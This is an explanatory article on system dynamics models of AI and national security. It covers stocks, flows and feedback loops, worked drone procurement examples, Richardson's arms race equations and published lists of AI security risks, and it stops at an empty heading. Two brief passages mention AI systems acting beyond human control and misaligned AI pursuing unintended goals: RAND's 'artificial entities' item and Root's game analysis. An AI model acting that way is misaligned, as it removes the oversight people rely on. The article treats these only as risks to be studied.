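# System dynamics models of AI and national security: what they include and which parameters drive their results

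## What a system dynamics model is

System dynamics is a method of computer simulation for quantities that feed back on one another over time. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the 1950s to explain why some factories swung between overtime and layoffs, and researchers have since applied it to cities, epidemics, national economies and war. A system dynamics model is a set of equations that tracks, for example, how many weapons a state has, how fast it buys them, how quickly they wear out, and how each of these numbers affects the others.

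National security involves many such mutual effects, and artificial intelligence adds more. For example, one state fields AI-guided drones, its rival notices and after some time buys drones and jammers, and the first state then revises its plans. Each step is easy to follow, but few people could predict from the steps alone how the two forces will compare in fifteen years.

### Stocks, flows and loops

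A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of drones an army has in service on a given day. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls, such as the number of drones the army buys per year. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) describes stocks as the memory of a system and notes that only flows can change them. A defence minister who wants more drones in service therefore has to speed up buying or slow down scrapping, and then wait for the number to rise.

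Causes and effects often form feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity leads to further changes in that same quantity. A reinforcing loop amplifies the original change. If state A adds weapons, for example, state B feels threatened and adds weapons too, which gives A a reason to add more. A balancing loop counteracts the original change. For example, the more drones an army has, the more it loses each year to crashes and wear, which holds the number down.

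Modellers usually sketch the loops in a causal loop diagram before they write any equations. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, with a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if the product of its signs is positive and balancing if it is negative. The arms race above has only plus signs, so it is reinforcing. The wear loop has one plus (more drones, more losses) and one minus (more losses, fewer drones), so it is balancing. The diagram contains no magnitudes, so it doesn't show which loop will dominate where several meet.

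A delay is the time between a cause and its effect, such as the two years that may pass between ordering a drone and fielding it. A parameter is a number the modeller sets that stays fixed during a run, such as the share of drones lost each year. Ford uses the word "structure" for the whole arrangement of stocks, flows, loops and delays. The model boundary separates what the model computes, what it takes as given and what it leaves out. A model of one army's drones can take purchases as given, but a model of an arms race has to compute them because each side's purchases depend on the other side's arms.

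Nobody has a good measure of some parameters, such as how threatened a government feels by a rival's drones. Forrester, quoted in Vail's *Military Applications of DYNAMO* (1968), argued for including such factors anyway, because leaving one out amounts to setting its effect to zero, the one value that is almost certainly wrong. This is a good reason to include an estimate, but it doesn't help modelers choose the estimate's size, and the results of models of AI and security depend heavily on that choice.

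### One stock, worked by hand

An army starts with 100 drones, buys 20 a year and each year loses 10 per cent of the drones it had at the start of that year. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are illustrative.) In the first year it loses 10 and ends with 110. In the second it loses 11 and ends with 119. In the third it loses 11.9 and ends with 127.1, since the model allows fractions of a drone. The yearly gain shrinks from 10 to 9 to 8.1, and the stock levels off at 200 drones, where the 10 per cent loss equals the 20 bought.

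In symbols, with S for the number of drones:

change in S per year = 20 − 0.1 × S

This equation has an exact solution, S = 200 − 100 × e^(−0.1t), where t is time in years and e is about 2.718. After ten years it gives 163 drones.

Continuing the hand calculation to year ten gives 165, which is slightly too high. The reason is that the yearly sum charges each year's losses to the drones present in January, although the force grows all year. A computer reduces the error by taking smaller steps:

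new stock = old stock + length of step × (purchases − losses)

With steps of a quarter of a year, the answer is 163.7, compared with an exact answer of 163.2. Most models of interest have many stocks and no exact solution, so they have to be calculated in steps. Vail describes how this works in DYNAMO, the programming language that MIT researchers wrote for the purpose in 1959. The user chooses the length of the step. At each step, the computer calculates the stocks, then any intermediate quantities, then the flows for the coming interval.

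In this model, the resting level is purchases divided by the loss rate, so it doesn't depend on the starting number. An army that began with 500 drones would also sink to 200. If the loss rate were 20 per cent instead of 10, the force would stay at 100. At a 10 per cent loss rate, the army takes about seven years to cover half the distance to its resting level, however many drones it buys. Doubling purchases to 40 a year raises the resting level to 400 drones but doesn't shorten that time.

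Real defence models link many such accounts. Voyer's *The U.S. Navy Submarine Fleet* models a force that numbered 71 boats in 2025, 53 of them attack submarines. Construction adds to the stock of active boats and retirement subtracts from it. Overhaul takes boats out of the active stock and later returns them, at a pace that depends on the size and experience of the shipyard workforce, which are accounts of their own. The length of an overhaul strongly affects how many boats are available. Submarines need repairs every four to six years. If an attack submarine sails for five years and then spends one in the yard, about nine of the 53 are in the yard at any time. If the overhaul takes two years, about fifteen are, which leaves the Navy with six fewer submarines available. Voyer's preferred policy includes a one-year overhaul for attack submarines and heavy hiring, which dilutes the workforce's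 experience and so calls for better training.

### Growth, levelling off, overshoot and oscillation

A reinforcing loop alone produces exponential growth. If a larger force won the army a larger budget, so that its purchases exceeded its losses by 10 per cent of the force each year, 100 drones would become 272 in ten years and double every seven. A balancing loop alone produces levelling off, as in the worked example. A model with both usually produces an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as the balancing loop comes to dominate. The use of drones might spread through an army this way, as units that have them teach the others until few untaught units remain.

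Overshoot also needs a delay. Suppose the army has 100 drones, buys 10 a year to replace its losses, and decides it wants 200. Each year its staff orders 20 drones, the number a force of 200 will lose in a year, plus half of the current shortfall. If the drones arrive within the year, the force climbs smoothly to 200. If they take two years to arrive, the staff sees no improvement at first and keeps placing large orders, which continue to arrive after the force reaches 200. The table gives the number of drones in service for both cases, and for a third in which the delay is also two years but the staff subtracts the drones already on order before ordering more.

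| Year | No delay | Two-year delay, staff ignores drones on order | Two-year delay, staff counts drones on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 184 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 197 | 214 | 198 |
| 6 | 200 | 276 | 204 |
| 8 | 200 | 236 | 200 |
| 12 | 200 | 171 | 200 |
| 17 | 200 | 220 | 200 |

In the middle column, the force overshoots its target by 76 drones, falls below it, then overshoots again. The ordering rule and the delay are enough to cause these swings, without any enemy action or budget crisis. The rule's one parameter is the share of the shortfall ordered each year, and if the staff ordered two thirds instead of half, the swings would never die out.

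Forrester's first case was General Electric, whose managers could not understand why their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half their staff. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls setting up columns for inventories, employees and orders in a notebook and working forward week by week under the company's own rules for hiring and stock-keeping. He found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant, so the swings did not need a business cycle to cause them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* compares the plants to a heating system whose fluctuations come from poor timing between the heater and the measuring device and have little to do with the weather.

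### Why people misjudge these systems

People find accumulation hard to understand, even without feedback loops or delays. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a shop each minute for half an hour. Nearly all could tell when the most people entered (96 per cent) and when the most left (95 per cent). Only 44 per cent could tell when the shop was fullest, which is when the two curves cross, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when arrivals most exceeded departures. Cronin and colleagues attribute this to the correlation heuristic, the expectation that a stock moves as its flows move.

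An intelligence analyst with this habit may report that the rival's force of 120 drones is shrinking because its purchases have dropped from 20 a year to 15. But at a 10 per cent annual loss rate, the force loses only 12 drones a year, so it is still growing.

It is debatable how deep this difficulty goes. Cronin and colleagues varied the display, the setting and the incentives, and people still made errors. Yet most participants in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* solved problems of this kind when they were presented in words, so some of the trouble probably lies in the graphs. Larger systems are likely to be harder to understand because they also involve feedback and delay. Lofdahl (2025), in *Using System Dynamics (SD) to Introduce Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which draws on models built for the US government, lists feedback, accumulation and nonlinearity (effects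 out of proportion to their causes) as separate sources of confusion for decision makers. The practical consequence is policy resistance, which Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, defines as the tendency of a system's response to defeat well-meant interventions. A military example is a jammer that works until the adversary changes its radio links.

### Military uses and neighbouring methods

Before he turned to management, Forrester built radar controls during the Second World War and led the design of the computer behind SAGE, the air defence system for North America. Military studies followed within a decade. Vail describes a 1966 model by Louis Abele, an army officer, of a rifle platoon losing strength under enemy fire, with seven stocks and about 80 equations. In the 1970s Ingalls Shipbuilding used a simulation to work out what the US Navy's delays and design changes had cost it on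 two shipbuilding programmes. The Navy settled for $447 million in June 1978, and at least $200 million of that rested on the model, according to *Naval Ship Production*, an article by the model's lead developer. Even so, Coyle (1989), in *System Dynamics and Defence Analysis*, still described the method as a relatively new tool for the military. Outside defence it was by then famous for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of the world economy that critics still dispute. Cunico, Elsawah and colleagues, in *System dynamics applications for defence combat modelling*, report little new work on combat models in the 1990s, a wave of models of insurgency and terrorism after 2000, and more recent models of command, sensing and drones.

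Three other methods address some of the same questions. Game theory looks for the choices that rational players would make in response to one another, whereas a system dynamics model gives each side a rule of behaviour and computes the results. Agent-based models simulate each soldier, vehicle or firm separately, while system dynamics works with totals, as the software maker AnyLogic explains. A wargame puts human players into a scenario, so it can produce ideas that no modeller would have written into an equation, but replaying it hundreds of times with one number changed is rarely practical.

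### Three terms from AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier capability is what such models can do. Fielded capability is what armed forces and agencies have in working use. It lags behind frontier capability because they have to test a system, buy it and train people to use it.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. The chips in a country's data centres are a stock, and imports are one of the flows into it. An export ban cuts the inflow but leaves the chips already in place, so the stock shrinks only as fast as chips fail or go out of date.

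An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. AI engineers also call these numbers parameters, but the word has a different meaning in system dynamics. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. In system dynamics terms, publication adds to the stock of capability that other states and groups hold, and there is no outflow through which the developer could take it back.

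## Which dimensions of AI and security a model should include

AI could affect almost everything a defence ministry does, and a model of every effect would be too large to build or check, so the modeller has to draw a boundary. Forrester's rule, which Richardson quotes in *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking*, is to find the boundary "that encompasses the smallest number of components" and still produces the behaviour under study.

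Richardson uses Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969) to show the benefit of a narrow model boundary. Critics attacked Forrester for modelling a city without its suburbs, but the simulated city still grew, stagnated and decayed. In a simplified version by Alfeld and Graham, every business suddenly becomes able to hire 30 per cent more people. Unemployment drops, newcomers arrive for the jobs, and unemployment returns to its old level. Richardson argues that if Forrester had included suburbs and national policy, the possibility that cities cause their own decay would never have emerged. The model shows only that a city can decay without outside causes, so other evidence is needed to determine whether real cities did.

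### Two tests for a factor

The first test for including a factor is whether it closes a feedback loop. The oil price affects armies, but a race between drones and jammers hardly affects the oil price, so a model of that race can take the price as given. A rival's drone force belongs inside the model's boundary because it affects a state's purchases and responds to them.

The second test is whether leaving the factor out would change the result. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, recommend running the whole model with and without the link in question. The modeller can then check whether the numbers, the pattern of behaviour or the best policy changes. In the drone-ordering example, removing the two-year delivery delay changes the pattern from large swings to a smooth climb.

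A ministry choosing between defences cares most about how they rank, which can depend on whether the model includes enemy adaptation. Suppose the ministry can buy jammers that stop 60 per cent of drone attacks or shelters that stop 40 per cent. The jammers are better if the enemy never adapts. But if the enemy halves the jammers' effect every year and can do nothing about the shelters, they stop more attacks than the shelters for only the first seven months. Over five years the jammers stop an average of 17 per cent of attacks, so the shelters are the better choice.

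Mass and Senge, like Forrester, warn against dropping a factor because the data on it are poor. A statistical test can fail to confirm a link because measurements are few or noisy, even though the link may govern how the model behaves. Mass and Senge's own test is limited because a modeller can apply it only to factors that somebody has thought of.

### Two published lists

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, interviewed senior national security figures and then described three pathways by which AI affects relations between states:

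- **Force and deterrence.** AI may speed up weapons science or lower the cost of a cyberattack.
- **National resources.** Computing power may become a decisive source of national strength.
- **Understanding the competitive environment.** AI may infer secrets from unprotected information or leave less time for decisions.

The paper excludes AI's effects on human cognition, perception and trust from its scope. Its list of uncertainties also omits adoption, meaning how well armed forces absorb the technology, although the interviewees often called it the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a diner whose jaw is wired shut. The omission follows from the paper's purpose of listing technical questions that AI companies can help answer.

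The other list comes from the research organisation RAND and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper written with Joel Predd. The five problems are:

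- **Wonder weapons.** A sudden breakthrough, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind, gives one state a decisive first-mover advantage.
- **Systemic shifts.** Widespread adoption changes the balance of power, for example between forces that hide and forces that search for them.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AI guides amateurs through the steps of developing dangerous weapons.
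- **Artificial entities.** An AI system acts on its own, possibly beyond human control.
- **Instability.** The race for AGI raises tension, and what states believe about a rival's progress can matter as much as the progress itself.

Both lists include the danger that states misjudge one another. RAND's list also covers AI adoption and failures of AI systems, which the OpenAI list of uncertainties leaves out. RAND's list omits decision speed, which Pruet and colleagues link to escalation spirals. Neither list includes how quickly an adversary finds a way round a new defence, although this factor reversed the ranking in the jammer example.

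Both lists mostly name effects. To include an effect in a system dynamics model, the modeller must also identify what it acts on in return. For example, one effect is that amateurs learn to build malware. If their attacks lead governments to restrict open-weight models, and the restrictions reduce the number of capable amateurs, the effect becomes part of a balancing loop. Items on the same list can also affect one another. In a talk summarised by NSI (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For instance, a state might hurry its own programme to avoid facing a rival's wonder weapon and so add to the instability.

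### Five factors that pass

Capability diffusion, the spread of capability from a leader to its followers, creates a balancing loop. A wider gap gives a follower more to copy, and copying narrows the gap. In a model without diffusion, the leader's advantage can last forever. How capability grows also matters. Pruet and colleagues compare a world in which AI improves gradually as resources increase with one in which it improves abruptly. In the first, a state that is behind loses more by attacking the leader's AI programme than by waiting. In the second, it has a stronger reason to attack.

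Decision speed is part of a reinforcing loop. When one side's systems can respond within minutes, the other side has less time to check a warning and may let machines choose more of its responses, which leaves the first side less time too. Pruet and colleagues note that believing there is time to respond is stabilising because it makes a pre-emptive strike less likely. Without this loop, a model would represent faster machines purely as a military gain.

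Escalation is a reinforcing loop when each reply is harsher than the act it answers, and it dies out when replies are milder. A model without escalation can compare two forces but can't show how a small incident becomes a war.

Defensive investment passes both tests, but it can belong to more than one loop. In the simplest loop, damage prompts spending, which reduces later damage once the new defences arrive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a loop that works through the rival, which has less reason to attack a state whose AI industry could survive. But RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) gives a missile defence good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent as an example of a wonder weapon. A rival that feared such a defence might build more missiles or strike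 first. The modeller has to decide which defences reassure a rival and which provoke it, and the direction of the result can depend on that choice.

Adversary adaptation passed the second test in the jammer example. It also creates a feedback loop, because an adversary has most reason to work on countering the defences that hurt it most.

| Factor | Stock | Main loop | Main parameter | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
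| Capability diffusion | Follower's capability | Balancing: a smaller gap leaves less to copy | Closing rate (d) | per year |
| Decision speed | Share of responses that machines choose without human approval | Reinforcing: one side's faster responses push the other to automate | Decision time at the start of the run | minutes |
| Escalation | Severity of the conflict | Reinforcing: each reply provokes another | Escalation factor (m) | none (a ratio) |
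| Defensive investment | Defences in service | Balancing: damage prompts spending, which reduces damage | Fielding time (p) | years |
| Adversary adaptation | Share of attacks a defence still stops | Balancing: the more effect a defence has left, the more of it the adversary removes each year | Countermeasure half-life (h) | years |

No single model needs all five stocks, because the choice depends on the period the model covers. A crisis may last only hours, during which fielded capability barely changes, so a crisis model can treat it as constant. A twenty-year model can reduce crises to a yearly chance of war. Some questions require slow and fast processes together. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned US missile submarines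 would not yet have gone on its first deployment. To study the risk that sensing outpaces submarine construction, a model needs both the growth of capability and the time it takes to build submarines.

### Companies, failures, politics and diplomacy

The table has no row for private companies, although they build the frontier models. Pruet and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at more than $100 billion in 2024, against about $140 billion for the US defence department's research, development and testing in 2025. They also report that the largest cloud companies were spending several times that $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Companies also have a reinforcing loop, since better models earn revenue that pays for more computing power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, includes investment and growth among its loops.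 The argument for leaving companies out is that their spending depends mainly on customers and investors and only slightly on a rival country's drones. A modeller studying an arms race can then take frontier growth as given and test several rates. This doesn't work when the policy under study acts on the companies themselves, as export controls and subsidies do.

The evidence for including failures of the AI itself is stronger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analysed the race between the United States and China as a game and added risks step by step. The simplest version led to mutual sabotage. Once the game included misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), cooperation became possible. This is Mass and Senge's test applied in game theory, and the factor changed the result. However, it is difficult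 to find the yearly rate of failures that an equation needs. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times with players acting as senior US officials. Exercises like this can show how officials might respond to a failure, but not how often failures occur. A modeller can still try a wide range of rates and report where the preferred policy changes.

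Domestic politics could restrain a war or an AI programme. The experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI might make war politically easier. In a model, casualties would raise opposition at home, and opposition would shorten the war. Machines that replace soldiers would weaken that balancing loop. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists political effects among five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. A model of peacetime budgets could reasonably omit a separate stock for opposition, because the strength of opposition differs greatly between countries and restraint, the rate at which cost and wear reduce a state's arms, can absorb part of it. In a model of a war, a fixed rate of restraint would hide the drop in political pressure that worried the experts.

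Leaving out diplomacy is the omission most likely to make a model too pessimistic. RAND's study of US and Chinese incentives found reasons to cooperate on all five hard problems and reasons for outright conflict on only one, wonder weapons. The two governments agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and CNAS reports that their leaders discussed AI again in May 2026 and ordered further talks. A modeller can represent an agreement as a drop in both sides' reactivity (how strongly each adds arms in response to the other) at a chosen date. This shows what an agreement would achieve but not whether the states would reach one. Modelling that would require a link from tension to pressure for talks, and there are too few agreements on military AI to estimate how strong that link is.

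### What a wider boundary costs

A model that leaves out third countries assumes that important AI capabilities will be expensive. Pruet and colleagues reason that if these capabilities require far more computing power than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. If they are cheap, small groups could reach them too, and a model of two states would miss much of the danger.

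ten Bhömer (2018), in *In Search For A Place In World Order*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), went to the other extreme and modelled state power in 217 countries. A Dutch network of national security analysts wanted to trace shifts in power among large states to key regions and then to the Netherlands, which a model of two countries can't do. The model has linked accounts for oil, population, the economy and the military, and others for matters such as corruption and press freedom.

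Ten Bhömer reports that the model's wide boundary led to missing data, unknown relationships between some of its parts, and parts that were too simple. The thesis filled gaps with curves fitted across many countries, for instance to estimate life expectancy from income. Ten Bhömer concluded that system dynamics suits the subject but that these problems make a good causal model very difficult to build. The thesis presents results for the United States, China and Russia.

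A model of two states that react to each other's arms needs two values of reactivity. If it included 217 states and each could react to every other, it would need 46,872. A model of two states that treats the rest of the world as one bloc would need only six, which seems the better compromise for most questions about AI and security.

Another way to handle many countries is to give each one very few variables. *National Power as Network Flow* (Poulshock, 2022) treats power as a single stock that trade increases and war reduces, so one number has to represent everything a state can do. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers it a mistake to use such totals to forecast whether a state can impose its will, because power has many dimensions and depends on the relationship between the states involved. The totals also depend heavily on the formula used. Ray Cline's formula from the 1970s, an example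 given by ten Bhömer, adds population, territory, economy and military strength, then multiplies the sum by a score for strategy and national will. Halving that score therefore has the same effect as halving the other four together.

RAND used a game instead of equations to consider a wider range of factors. In Tsunami, players act as national leaders bringing AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games. Players can bargain, stall or worry about their own public without a rule for it, so a game is useful for finding factors missing from a model, though it doesn't measure how strong they are. For instance, a modeller who saw players slow their AI programmes for fear of unrest could add that link to a model and compare runs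 with and without it to see whether the preferred policy changes.

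## The equations of a two-nation arms race

Most models of arms races derive from a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson (not the Richardson who wrote on model boundaries), a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), the economist Ron Smith compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Researchers still build on them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, uses two equations of the same family to model a race between offensive and defensive capabilities.

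### The terms

Let x be the arms of state A and y the arms of state B. Each is a stock, and Richardson's equations give the rate at which it changes per year:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms. If A's reactivity k is 0.20, A adds 20 units a year for every 100 units B holds. The term −ax is restraint, which Richardson attributed to the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences. If a is 0.25, every 100 units A holds reduce its yearly growth by 25 units. The constant g is grievance, which covers old quarrels and ambitions. A would arm at this rate even if neither side had weapons, and g is negative if A is content. In B's equation, l is reactivity, b is restraint and h is grievance.

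Richardson left open what x and y count, and Smith lists military spending, warships and warheads among the possibilities. Richardson first defined x as preparedness for war, but in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938) he redefined it as "threats minus co-operation", because states trade and correspond while they threaten each other. On that definition, x is negative when co-operation outweighs the threats.

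### When arms settle and when they run away

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero. A's equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a and B's gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting one into the other gives the resting levels:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

These levels matter only if arms move towards them. If A permanently adds one unit, B's resting level rises by l/b, which raises A's by k/a times that amount, or kl/(ab). Each round of reactions is smaller than the last if ab is greater than kl, so arms settle, and larger if ab is less than kl, so arms keep growing.

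The exact solution confirms this. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that a departure from the resting levels is a mix of two parts, which grow or shrink at the yearly rates

½ × [−(a + b) ± √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

The rate is always negative with the minus sign, but with the plus sign it is negative only if the square root is smaller than a + b, which requires ab > kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret ab as the two states' economic self-restraint and kl as their mutual fear. They also prove that a long enough reaction delay can destabilise a race even when ab > kl.

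Because the condition compares products, one highly reactive state isn't enough to cause a race. Suppose both restraints are 0.25, so ab is 0.0625. If A's reactivity is 0.5 and B's is 0.1, kl is 0.05 and arms levels settle. If B's reactivity rises to 0.15, kl is 0.075 and they grow without limit. The grievances g and h aren't in the condition, so they affect the level at which arms settle but not whether they settle.

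If the two states are identical, x = y and the equation simplifies to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, with a resting level of g/(a − k). With a = 0.25, k = 0.20 and g = 5, that is 5/0.05 = 100 units each. At that level, each state adds 20 units in reaction to the other and 5 from grievance, while restraint removes 25. Without any reaction (k = 0), each would hold only 20 units. The table starts both states at 50 units and changes only their reactivity.

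| Year | k = 0.20 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 70 | 100 | 147 |
| 20 | 82 | 150 | 308 |
| 30 | 89 | 200 | 572 |
| 40 | 93 | 250 | 1,008 |

At k = 0.25 reaction and restraint cancel, and arms rise by 5 units a year, the amount of the grievance term. At k = 0.30 arms grow fastest in percentage terms at the start, when the 5 units are large relative to the stock. The growth rate then falls towards k − a, or 5 per cent a year, at which arms double in about 14 years.

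Two contented states can also end up in an arms race. If k is 0.30 and both grievances are −5, the resting level is again 100, but any departure from it grows. States that start with 99 units each disarm, and states that start with 101 each build up without limit. The lecture notes quote Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame as aggressive intention "is really only defensiveness".

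A third state makes a race more likely. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. In the example with k = 0.20, suppose that there are three identical states and each reacts to each of the other two as strongly as it did to its one rival. Total reactivity is then 0.40 against a restraint of 0.25, so arms that would have settled at 100 with two states instead grow by 15 per cent a year in the long run.

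Richardson interpreted unlimited growth in arms as a sign of coming war, although his equations contain no decision to fight. The critic Professor Piaggio thought infinite arms spending more naturally implied bankruptcy. Diehl (2020), in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, recounts the exchange and considers neither outcome plausible if the model is read strictly. By Richardson's count, historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. A model run in which arms grow without limit is therefore weak evidence about whether war follows.

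### Forrester, Kreutzer and mistaken estimates

In Richardson's equations, each state knows the other's arms exactly and without delay. He also tried a version in which each state reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own. In that version, arms levels always settle, because a state that pulls ahead has less reason to buy more arms. Richardson judged it inadequate because arms races do occur.

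System dynamics modellers nevertheless showed how states that only want to keep up with each other can end up in a race. In *Elements of Control in Alliance Force Development*, White (1981) gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact each a desired force ratio, and argued that two such goal-seeking loops competing over one ratio can make both forces grow continuously. After discussions in Moscow in autumn 1983, Forrester wrote a simple arms race model in spring 1984. His MIT colleagues John Sterman and David Kreutzer turned it into a computer workshop, which they tried out on students, arms control experts and Soviet visitors.

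Kreutzer's *A Microcomputer Workshop Exploring The Dynamics of Arms Races* describes how each state orders weapons. The state estimates its rival's arms, with a delay and possibly a bias. It adds its desired margin of superiority to get a target, then orders weapons to close the gap between that target and its estimate of its own arms. The weapons arrive after a procurement delay and wear out after an average life.

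Both states start with 100 units of arms, estimate each other's arms accurately and want only parity, so neither arsenal changes. Kreutzer then makes X overestimate Y's arms by 10 per cent. If he holds Y's arms constant, X's arms level off somewhat higher. Once Y can respond, both arsenals grow indefinitely, although neither government wants more than equality. If X also wants 10 per cent more arms than Y, they grow faster. When Y decides in year 30 to accept 25 per cent fewer arms than X, both arsenals slowly shrink.

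A simplified version without the delays makes these results easy to check. If each state closes a fixed share of the gap to its target every year, the equations are Richardson's with no grievance, and the stability condition depends only on the two targets. Arms grow if the product of the two targets, each expressed as a multiple of the rival's true arms, is above one, and shrink if it is below one. If both states aim for parity, the product is one, so any exaggeration of the rival's arms makes arms grow. X's bias and desired margin give 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Y's concession lowers the product to 1.21 × 0.75 = 0.91, so arms decline slowly.

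In another run both states aim for 15 per cent fewer arms than the other, and arms still grow. The two targets multiply to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, so in the simplified version arms grow only if the biases together exaggerate by at least 38 per cent. By this point Kreutzer had set larger biases that he calls more realistic, but he gives no measurements to support them. He presents the runs as a logical exercise to provoke discussion, not as an analysis of the American and Soviet arsenals.

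*A mathematical model of arm races* (2025), in the Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation, also distinguishes rivals' true military strength from their "estimated military strength", a new concept for what others think they have. It models how the two evolve together.

Richardson's equations can illustrate why it matters to separate delay from bias in estimates of a rival's arms. If each state reacts to an estimate that lags but eventually catches up with the truth, the identical states with k = 0.20 still settle at 100 units. If both overestimate by 10 per cent, their effective reactivity to each other's true arms is 0.22, and they settle at 167. If both overestimate by 25 per cent, their effective reactivity is 0.25, which equals restraint, and arms never settle.

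### How well the equations fit real arms

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. The alliances were similar in size, so he assumed that they had the same reactivity, k, and restraint, a. Adding the two equations then shows that the yearly increase in total spending should rise linearly with total spending, with slope k − a.

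The four points for 1909 to 1913 lie close to such a line. Its slope is about 0.73 a year, and it reaches zero growth when total spending is about £195 million. Actual spending in 1909 was slightly higher.

| Year | Total defence budgets, £ million | Excess over £195 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

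The excess roughly doubled every year, as a slope of 0.73 implies. Richardson wrote that he was "incredulous about the marvelously good fit", in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces. But he fitted a line, which has two adjustable numbers, to only four points, all from the same race. The slope gives only the difference between reactivity and restraint, not the value of either. Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of a domestic military industry, or because both sides are responding to a third country.

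Later tests have mostly not supported the model. According to Smith, most surveys find limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in data on military spending or capability over time. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their spending fitted an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' spending was linked in the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations require.

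A researcher has to make many choices before testing the model, such as whether to measure spending or warheads, which exchange rate to use, and how many years of lag to allow. Smith warns that a failed test may therefore reflect a bad choice and not a bad model, and that a researcher who keeps trying can usually find a version that confirms what he already believed. *Richardson Arms Model under with Partially Unknown Parameters* (Nakonechnyi, Kapustian and Shakotko, 2026) treats the parameters as only partly known and notes that the outcomes range from stable disarmament to an unbounded race.

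### States that plan ahead

The main theoretical objection is that Richardson's states follow a rule instead of planning, as governments do. Richardson conceded that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that thinks ahead would foresee its rival's reply and might decide that buying more arms wasn't worth it.

Simaan and Cruz (1975) give the standard reply in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*. They model the build-up as a game with many stages, in which each state chooses its best strategy given the other's. If costs are quadratic (they rise with the square of the quantity), the best strategies have the same structure as Richardson's equations. A state can therefore plan carefully and still behave as if it followed his rule.

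A much simpler case than theirs shows why. Suppose A wants to be 25 units ahead of B but dislikes paying for arms, and so picks the x that minimises

(y + 25 − x)² + 0.25x²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 0.8y + 20. If A closes a quarter of the gap between this target and its actual arms each year, then

dx/dt = 0.25 × (0.8y + 20 − x) = 0.20y − 0.25x + 5

This is the equation from the first worked example, with the same three numbers.

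The reply justifies the form of the equations but not the assumption that k and a are constants. In this derivation they depend on what arms cost and what the state wants, so a treaty or a new weapon can change them. A modeller who estimates k from past spending and holds it fixed while testing a new policy may get the wrong answer. Something similar may have happened with the India–Pakistan equations after 1997.

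It also does not answer Dieter Senghaas, a critic whom Smith quotes, who thinks that each country arms because of its internal policy imperatives and not much in response to its rival. If he is right, k is close to zero. The statistical record gives him some support.

### What AI could change in the terms

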